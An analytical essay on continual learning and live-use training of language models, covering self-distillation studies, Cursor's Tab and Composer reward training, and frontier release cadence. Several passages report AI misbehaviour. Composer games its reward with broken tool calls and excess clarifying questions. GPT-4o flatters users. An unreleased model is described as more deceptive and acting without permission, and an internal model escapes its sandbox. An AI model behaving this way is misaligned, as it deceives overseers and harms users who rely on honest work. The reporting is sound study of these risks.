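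An early mistake also weakens the signal. Suppose the student decides at token 50 that the learning rate is to blame, and spends the other 1,950 tokens adjusting it. The comparison at token 50 is valuable, but after that the teacher is continuing a plan it wouldn't have chosen, so its probabilities contain little about how to find the real fault. Patel mentions a possible fix, trajectory-refined distillation, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onward. The student would then train partly on text it didn't write, which could bring back some of the forgetting that on-policy training helps to avoid.

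### Tests of self-distillation

The main experiments supporting the method are in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). The teacher was given an expert's example answer to each task instead of notes from a session. On a tool-use test, the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 solved 42% of the tasks by itself and 100% with the examples in its context window, so the model with the examples was a good teacher for the student. When one model was then trained on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on.

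The researchers also tried to teach the model new facts, using Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles alone | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
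| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

After self-distillation, the model did almost as well as it would with the article at hand, which an agent would need to do before it could throw away its notes. But learning these facts took more than a single reading. The articles totalled about 200,000 tokens, and the researchers generated a set of questions and answers about five times as long.

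The method depends on in-context learning, because the student can learn from the notes only if the teacher can use them. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-weight model. This trend is encouraging for frontier models, which are far larger. The drawbacks were modest. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, the student still forgot a little, and it sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when it had no text.

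Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results over a longer sequence in *Denser ≠ Better*. They used a related method called SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback, such as error messages, instead of a correct example. They trained the model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, the SDPO model solved 56.4% of a set of competition problems, compared with 44.7% for a model trained by GRPO. By the end of the fourth stage, the SDPO model solved only 34.4%, barely above the 32.7% it had started with. Its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9% before any training to 9.9%. The GRPO model finished above its starting point in every category.

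Those results came from a teacher whose weights stayed fixed. In another version, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at every step, and the model collapsed after the third stage. Wang and colleagues think that quirks in the student's writing passed into the teacher, which then reinforced them. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score on five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%. A company could do something similar overnight by using the previous day's checkpoint as the teacher, but the fixed teacher's results show that a stable teacher alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

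The two teams gave their teachers different information and trained on different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that a model can learn a great deal from each attempt through self-distillation, but that learning this quickly is also a risk.

### Learning from tasks that happen only once

Those experiments used prepared datasets that the model could go through repeatedly. *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real job. It put an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 through 100 scenarios, once each. In every scenario, another AI model played a user who tried over several turns to talk Qwen into breaking its instructions, and who changed tactics as Qwen improved. An automatic checker scored the result.

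The system stored the record of each scenario in a buffer. While the model worked on new scenarios, a second program trained an adapter on a random selection of recent records and loaded the new weights into the working model. With self-distillation, a record could stay in the buffer for up to 50 updates, so the system could keep learning from it even though the scenario never happened again.

At the start, the model resisted 27.2% of the attacks. Putting examples from earlier scenarios into its context window didn't improve its final score, which was 24.1%. The best ordinary RL method reached 49.0%, and self-distillation reached 75.2%. Those final scores include scenarios the model had already trained on. On scenarios it hadn't yet seen, it averaged 61.2% with self-distillation and 28.3% with examples in context.

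One job could plausibly supply a hundred attempts, so this is the strongest evidence here that a model can improve its weights from so few. But it covers only one narrow skill, with an automatic checker for every attempt. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same type, so the model may have lost unrelated abilities. With one of the RL methods, keeping old records in the buffer longer for reuse improved results up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

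### Deciding which attempts were good

Many jobs have no automatic way to check the work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a less reliable judge decides which attempts a model should learn from. The models were very small versions of Qwen 3, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights. In most of the experiments, the smaller one worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, a program trained its adapter on the attempts the judge had accepted, along with recent lessons. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some a year long.

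The model initially scored 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed near that level, and one life that ran for a year ended at 61. When the model judged its own work, it scored 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In five year-long lives, the model judged itself after receiving the user's reaction. Scores in these lives peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Adapters designed to protect old learning didn't stop the decline.

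Kongsilp then handed the judging to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version counted polite thanks as success. On the first night, three of its five lives trained on one to three failed attempts that the user had been polite about, and by the next day their scores were between 0 and 3. A stricter version waited for a clear verdict, and four of its five lives still scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so these lives had only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their lessons had been real successes. Kongsilp did not determine the cause of the decline.

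Customer-service tasks were harder still, because the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database. The agent had actually failed in 80% of the conversations the strict judge accepted. The 1.7-billion-weight model's overall score fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It still fell to 13% when the true outcome decided which conversations the model learned from. Most of those conversations were airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often. Its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, dropped from 32% to 10%.

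A research agent's supervisor can easily be in the same position as those customers. An exciting result may turn out weeks later to come from a bug, and by then the agent has trained for many nights on the work that produced it.

These models may be thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and larger models may judge their own work better. They also learned only very basic skills. The shopping model bought something in only 19% of tests before training. After two weeks of training on attempts judged by their true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but it chose products no better than before. The nightly training mostly taught the models to imitate accepted attempts, so self-distillation or RL might have kept working for longer.

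### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used no gradients in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They showed a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and let it write Python code to read and change its own weights. In each session it could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare an edited copy with the original on the same problems. Before submitting an edit, the system tested it on further problems that the session couldn't otherwise use.

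The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers hit the length limit. The original model had hit it on one problem by repeating the same sentence 549 times. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions, and two of the three edits it submitted brought statistically significant gains. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can keep building on its own edits. Under an earlier version of the procedure, a 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights made only edits that reduced their performance.

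The edit is attractive for a working agent because the sessions that produced the largest gains took only a few hours on a single chip. But it corrected a general bad habit, using graded answers to many problems. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a model could store in its weights something it had learned from one incident.

### How small the models were

The 3-terabyte checkpoint that *AI 2027* assumes would hold 1.5 trillion weights at two bytes each. That is about 55 times as many as the model that edited itself, 190 times as many as the one in the CLaaS experiment, and 2,500 times as many as Kongsilp's smaller model. Researchers have also designed networks, such as Google's Titans, in which some weights change as the model reads. The largest published test of Titans used 760 million weights, according to the forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

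Using a larger model probably helps with some of these difficulties. Self-distillation worked better in larger models, and only the largest model that Fan and colleagues tested could improve itself. A larger model is less clearly helpful when feedback is scarce or misleading, because even a very capable agent can't learn from a result that nobody has checked.

### Practice in simulations

Patel also describes a more speculative way to get more out of limited experience, which he calls "dreaming". The agent would use its experience on the job to build a simulation of its work, practise in it repeatedly, and train its weights on the results. He cites EfficientZero, an AI system that learned to play Atari games. Given two hours with an unfamiliar game, he says, it would probably beat a human beginner who had the same two hours, because it played dozens of simulated games for each step of the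 real one. A workplace is much harder to simulate than a video game, but parts of a research job might be manageable. After losing Tuesday to a fault in the data-loading software, our agent could plant similar faults in copies of that software and practise finding them overnight. One incident would then provide thousands of exercises that could be replayed and checked, but if the agent had misunderstood the original fault, a simulation based on its understanding would repeat the error.

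## Which working products are already trained on live use?

The models in those experiments were mostly small, and their users were simulated. But a few companies have trained working products on the reactions of real customers. The clearest examples come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor of the same name.

### Autocomplete with a new version every two hours

Cursor Tab is an autocomplete feature for code. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next change, and the editor may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In September 2025 the feature was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

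Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted the model to make one only when the programmer would probably accept it. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate small model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used RL to change the Tab model itself. In a simplified version of its scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

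0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show similar ones. At 10% the expected reward is −0.15, and showing nothing is better. A developer could set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

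The training program uses a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the weights from the formula

∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇ ln π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward for that action, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave it. E is an average over the model's own actions. The formula holds only if those actions came from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor needs fresh data, which it can get only by releasing the new checkpoint to users. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrived evenly through the day, each update would have had 25 to 33 million requests.

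The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79, and the unwanted ones would drop from 70 to 49. That is a real improvement for someone trying to concentrate, but it came mostly from holding back bad suggestions, and the figures are not evidence that the model got better at writing code.

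### A coding agent on a five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is closer to a research agent because it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described how Cursor was training it on live use. Until then, Cursor had relied mainly on simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but simulating the person who instructs the agent is much harder. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

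One cycle works like this:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction, and converts their responses into rewards.
2. A training program uses the rewards to calculate a change to all the model's weights, and applies it.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
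4. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Users get the new version through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. As with Tab, speed matters because it keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the largest is in speed, not the quality of the work. Cursor did not report the starting rates. If 10% of conversations had led to a complaint before, and the 3.13% is a relative change,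 about 9.7% would have afterwards. Cursor would need roughly 75,000 conversations with each version to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, explained that the company built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. One checkpoint takes up about a terabyte, a third of the size that *AI 2027* gives for Agent-2. During simulated training, Cursor produced a new checkpoint every few minutes and had to send it to computers on other continents. Only some of the weights change at each step, so it sent just the differences, which might be a twentieth of the full size. The transfer usually took less than a minute, and the receiving servers paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. Cursor uses the same system for its live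 updates, so a company can already move a very large model to new weights every few hours.

Cassano and his co-guest, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks, also explained why Cursor doesn't rely on live training alone. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and a real user's request gets only one, whereas a simulation can supply 16 or 128. Chips also sit idle while the system waits for people to react, and failed attempts affect paying customers. A poor model would have few users and so get little feedback, which means Cursor has to make the model good by other means before it can use live training to improve it.

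The next version supports this. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credited the improvement to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and new training methods. It doesn't mention live users. One of the new methods is a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher sees a hint about a particular mistake. If the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint might list the available tools.

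Composer 2.5 also started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, which suggests that Cursor went back to the base model instead of continuing from weights it had trained on live use. One update every five hours would make about 1,750 a year. If Cursor starts again from the base model for each new version, no model would go through that many updates in a row, so Cursor's experience provides little evidence about whether a model can be updated for a year without forgetting.

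### Two faults in Composer's reward

During live training, Composer twice found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to issue a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. A broken call removes the example from the training data, which is as good as a reward of 0. Tab's reward also includes an option worth 0, but Cursor added that one deliberately, while Composer's was an accidental result of the rule for cleaning the data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In this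 example, a broken call would then earn −1, making a real attempt the better choice again.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function, but it hasn't published the details.

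Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object if they don't get it, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

This argument has some merit, but it depends on the reward capturing what users want, as they say themselves, and in both of these cases it didn't. Cursor caught the excessive questions by watching how often Composer edited code, a statistic it could also have tracked in a simulation. It has also used AI monitoring tools to catch hacks that no user ever saw, during training on synthetic tasks. In one task, Composer 2.5 recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface.

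Users can also object only to what they notice. A programmer sees at once that an agent has asked a question instead of editing a file, but may take three months to discover a security hole. At five hours a cycle, the model could have been updated more than 400 more times by then.

### When users like the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that many users enjoyed because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

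Part of the cause was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.65. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

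The new version's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

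This is a more serious problem for live training than Composer's broken tool calls, because users approved of the behaviour. Kongsilp's simulated shopping agents failed in a similar way when the judge treated polite thanks as success. Programmers have some protection because they are unlikely to approve of code that doesn't run, but people who ask a chatbot whether to quit their job have no similar way to check the answer.

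A faster cycle would also have made the damage harder to undo. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem. With updates every five hours, it could have released 14 more checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before, and it would have had to work out which was the last good one. In practice, the weights stayed fixed between updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so although the name stayed the same, the model was updated periodically, with some live data in the training.

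### Grok's weekly updates

xAI made a more ambitious promise with Grok 4.20 (also written Grok 4.2). It launched the model as a public beta on 17 February 2026 and said the model would improve every week. If each improvement meant new weights trained on recent use, this would amount to rolling updates at a frontier developer.

The public record doesn't fully confirm the promised weekly upgrades. Grok 4.20 Beta 2 arrived on 3 March, two weeks after the first version, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories. Musk said on 18 March that the weekly upgrades were continuing, and xAI may have made smaller changes without announcing them. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* reported that the update followed instructions better, made fewer things up, displayed scientific notation more cleanly and was more precise about when to search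 for images. These improvements don't show that the model's weights changed, because although further training could produce all of them, so could changes to the instructions and software around the model, at least in part.

xAI used some data from real use in training. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions a mix of synthetic and production data in a passage on teaching the model to refuse illegal requests, but doesn't state how quickly the production data was used. Outside developers could choose a version that stayed the same. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) recorded that xAI's documentation in June offered them models with "0309" in their names, which looks like the date of a version saved on 9 March.

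Musk later planned separate models, and by late June he was promising one trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to Sina's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型* (2026). In November, Grok 4.8 was going through the usual sequence of pre-training, RL and a limited rollout, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported. xAI has shown that it can update a model often and that it trains on live data, but it hasn't shown that it combines the two in a weekly cycle.

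Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. This gave xAI a team that had already trained a product on live use. The two companies were working together before the purchase closed, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, released in July, was "trained alongside Cursor". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) confirms that the company trained the model partly on users' interactions with its AI. xAI then made Grok 4.6 by continuing to train the Grok 4.5 checkpoint on data that included anonymised records of work in Cursor, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6*. Records from a coding product therefore now help to train a frontier developer's general model,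 but the model is updated through numbered releases.

It is unclear what happened to the five-hour cycle. In November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, featured Grok 4.7, and its menu of models listed Grok but not Composer. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build by the end of the month. SpaceXAI could apply Cursor's method to Grok, which would make it the first frontier developer known to run rolling updates from live use.

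### How coding sessions differ from research

Tab and Composer are examples of rolling updates. None of these companies has described a product in which one agent's weights change based on its own work. Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. These versions would come closer to learning a specific job, though each would still pool many people's sessions.

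Cursor's experience suggests that the mechanics of OpenBrain's method could work. With tens of thousands of chips, far fewer than the largest developers have, Cursor collected data, updated a model, tested it and replaced the working copies several times a day, more often than the once a day that OpenBrain needs.

But research would provide much less feedback. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, and there are enough of them to measure a change of a few percent. A thousand research agents that each finished one job a day would need five months to produce the 150,000 results required for the A/B comparison in the earlier example, and many research jobs last longer than a day. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen its cycle as its agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on those tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be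 judging a finished result.

Cursor's sessions also share much the same goal. Whatever the program is for, a user who keeps an edit probably found it useful, so one reward can work for all users. Research has no such simple sign of success, since a failed experiment can still be useful if it rules out a bad idea. *AI 2027* avoids much of this problem by having OpenBrain train mainly on scored practice tasks. Cursor made most of Composer's progress the same way and used its live cycle for the last few percent.

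## How often do frontier developers replace their models?

Cursor gave Composer new weights every five hours, but Composer was built on another company's open-weight model. The companies that build the strongest models from scratch release new ones weeks or months apart, though in September 2026 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models on three separate dates.

### Release dates since the start of 2025

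The table covers general-purpose language models of every size from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google. It leaves out models specialised for coding or chat, "pro" versions that use more computing power on each answer, and models available only to selected customers. The numbers in brackets are days of the month.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o3-mini (31) | |
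| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27) | Sonnet 3.7 (19*) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 (14), o3 and o4-mini (16) | |
| May 2025 | | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (14*) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (7) | Opus 4.1 (5*) |
| September 2025 | | Sonnet 4.5 (29*) |
| October 2025 | | Haiku 4.5 (15) |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (13) | Opus 4.5 (24) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (11) | |
| February 2026 | | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) |
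| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17) | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (24) | Opus 4.7 (16) |
| May 2026 | | Opus 4.8 (28) |
| June 2026 | | Fable 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9) | Opus 5 (24) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra (day unclear) | Haiku 5.5 (7) |
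| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) | Fable 5.2 (9) |

The dates for OpenAI's models up to July 2026 come from its *Changelog*, which records when outside developers could first use each model. Most of the later dates come from its system cards, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). These reports accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards. The newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Sol.

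The release dates for most Claude models are based on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives the earliest date the company might withdraw each model. That date appears to be exactly a year after release. For example, Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, and its earliest withdrawal date is 22 September 2027. An asterisk marks a date taken instead from the model's technical name, which shows when Anthropic saved that version. This can be a few days before release. Anthropic announced the latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

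The next table gives the number of days between consecutive releases, from shortest to longest, and the median. Each gap counts toward the year in which it ended. The last two columns include only each company's top models. For OpenAI, these are GPT-4.5, o3, the main GPT-5 models and Astra. For Anthropic, they are Sonnet 3.7, then Opus, then Fable.

| | Gaps, all releases | Median | Gaps, top model only | Median |
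|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025 | 2, 27, 28, 46, 98, 113 | 37 | 28, 48, 98, 113 | 73 |
| OpenAI 2026 | 7, 12, 19, 38, 49, 56, 76, 84 | 43.5 | 50, 56, 75, 76, 84 | 75 |
| Anthropic 2025 | 16, 40, 55, 83, 84 | 55 | 83, 84, 111 | 84 |
| Anthropic 2026 | 6, 9, 12, 12, 21, 21, 24, 33, 39, 42, 58, 73 | 22.5 | 12, 42, 69, 70, 73, 84 | 69.5 |

OpenAI's median gap between releases in 2026 is 43.5 days, halfway between the middle two gaps of 38 and 49 days. This leaves out GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists that model's safety document between documents from 7 and 29 October. If the model was released in that period, including it would lower the median to between 25 and 38 days, depending on the date.

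In *AI 2027*, the gap between one model and the next is one day. Anthropic came closest, with a median gap that fell from 55 days to 22.5, a factor of about 2.4. If the median shrank by the same factor every year, it would be about 9 days in 2027, about 4 in 2028, and less than one day in 2030.

But most of that fall comes from the number of models Anthropic sells, which now come in four sizes (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable). If a company updates each of four sizes every 12 weeks and spaces the releases evenly, it releases a model every three weeks, but a customer who uses only one size gets a new model every 12 weeks. The replacement rate for top models has changed much less. Anthropic and OpenAI each replaced their top model about every ten weeks in 2026, which is slightly faster than in 2025 for Anthropic and no faster for OpenAI.

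### What a new version number means

A new release isn't necessarily better at research. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, at half the price of the models they replaced. Both scored slightly lower than their predecessors on OpenAI's test of debugging problems from its own research, some of which take experienced researchers hours or days. GPT-6 Sol also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at optimising the low-level programs that run on AI chips. A company choosing a research agent would have had little reason to switch to GPT-6 Sol except its lower price.

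A new version number also doesn't show how much training went into the model. The developer might have pre-trained a new base model or given the existing one more post-training. xAI disclosed that Grok 4.6 continued from a Grok 4.5 checkpoint, but OpenAI and Anthropic usually reveal less.

Developers are clearest about versions of the same model. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that Fable has extra safeguards that make it suitable for general release. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding agents. It came out 34 days after GPT-5.2, an example of how quickly a company can turn a general model into a more specialised one.

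The evidence for successive numbered models is indirect. OpenAI says its alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra included changes to the mix of pre-training data. That suggests at least some new pre-training, since post-training alone wouldn't involve that data. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best clue is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. APIYI (2026), a reseller, lists 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry, lists 18 May for its successor. If these weak sources are right, OpenAI added newer data, but it could have either trained a new base model or trained the old one further.

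Counting only numbered releases also misses many smaller updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents that the company released both models on 22 September and replaced them on 7 October without changing their names. It updated Luna again on 29 October. On 5 May, OpenAI began offering developers the model behind ordinary ChatGPT conversations as "chat-latest", and it updated that model on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. One of its safety comparisons has separate columns for GPT-5.5 Instant, the May update and the June update. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI said it was "continually iterating" on its models and warned that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it first published.

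Adding these updates and the separate coding and chat models gives OpenAI 19 gaps in 2026. In order, they are 34, 27, 14, 7, 2, 11, 1, 38, 11, 23, 27, 15, 28, 28, 19, 7, 8, 22 and 19 days. The median is 19 days, less than half the figure for numbered models. These changes are spread over several products, so no single model changed that often, and the list excludes any changes OpenAI didn't announce.

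Some visible improvements don't involve new weights. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers by improving the software that runs it, and said the weights had not changed.

### Models the public does not see

Companies also decide when to release a model they have already trained. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna 90 minutes after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, according to Last Week in AI. That is too little time to train a model, so OpenAI must have had both ready.

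It is harder to find out how long developers hold a finished model before releasing it. OpenAI gave a few organisations access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the general release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions "multiple weeks" spent looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system's defences. If most of that work came after the main training, the weights were probably about a month old at general release.

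The wait for GPT-6 Astra was probably longer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after it found that the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. Astra also had to pass alignment tests that could block its internal use, then go through a period of restricted use, before OpenAI made it widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. OpenAI gives no dates for these steps, so it is unclear whether they could fit into a daily schedule.

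Some models are never released. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Last Week in AI, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company scrapped it because internal testers found that it was more deceptive and tended to go ahead without asking permission. The public record therefore shows a 75-day gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI produced at least one version in between. The episode also shows that a newer checkpoint may be worse in ways that make it unusable, a risk of frequent updates that release counts don't capture.

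GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it is the OpenAI model most relevant to automated research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI had been using the model internally with controls similar to those for customers.

Anthropic also has models in use that it hasn't released. On 7 November 2026, the news digest *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Fable 5.2 came out two days later, and it may or may not have been the same model. The digest also covered an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled, although most of the evidence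 was redacted. A faster pace would make frequent internal updates more useful, but it doesn't show that Anthropic makes them.

Neither company appears to have said whether its researchers use checkpoints from an RL run still in progress. Doing so would be the closest real equivalent to OpenBrain's method, and outsiders would see nothing of it until the next release.

Unfinished checkpoints already work as agents during training. Most of the nine cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 happened during RL training, according to Last Week in AI. In one, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped its isolated environment and reached an outside chatbot. But these models were mostly practising on training tasks, which doesn't show that the company trusted them with real research.

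### Are the gaps closing in on daily updates?

This record could mean that the gaps between releases are shrinking and that releases will eventually merge into rolling updates. The frequent updates to GPT-6 Luna fit this reading, as does GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that OpenAI could produce a new version of its largest model within a month.

Release dates are weak evidence for continuous training, because the time between top model releases has hardly changed. They are also weak evidence against it, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own use and a count of public releases would have missed its daily updates. Customers also have reason to want fewer changes, since they have to retest their software with each new model. Anthropic gives them at least 60 days' notice before it retires an old one. A company doesn't need to give that much notice before updating its own research agents, so it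 could update them far more often while keeping the same public schedule.

Other commentators conclude the opposite, that frequent releases leave little reason to train a model while it works. Mowshowitz argued in February 2026 that models in general are already learning continuously, in the sense that a better one arrives every few months. Anyone who trains extra knowledge into a model's weights then has to repeat the training on the next model or stay one model behind. The economist Samuel Hammond wrote the same month that, as long as companies keep releasing smarter base models every few months, there may not be "a huge amount to gain" from true continual learning beyond what models can already learn in context.

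Frequent model replacement is a serious objection to individual on-the-job learning, because an adapter trained for one set of weights generally won't work properly on a different base model. If the agent that found the skipped file gets a new base model every 70 days, a lesson it learns on day 60 is useful for only ten days.

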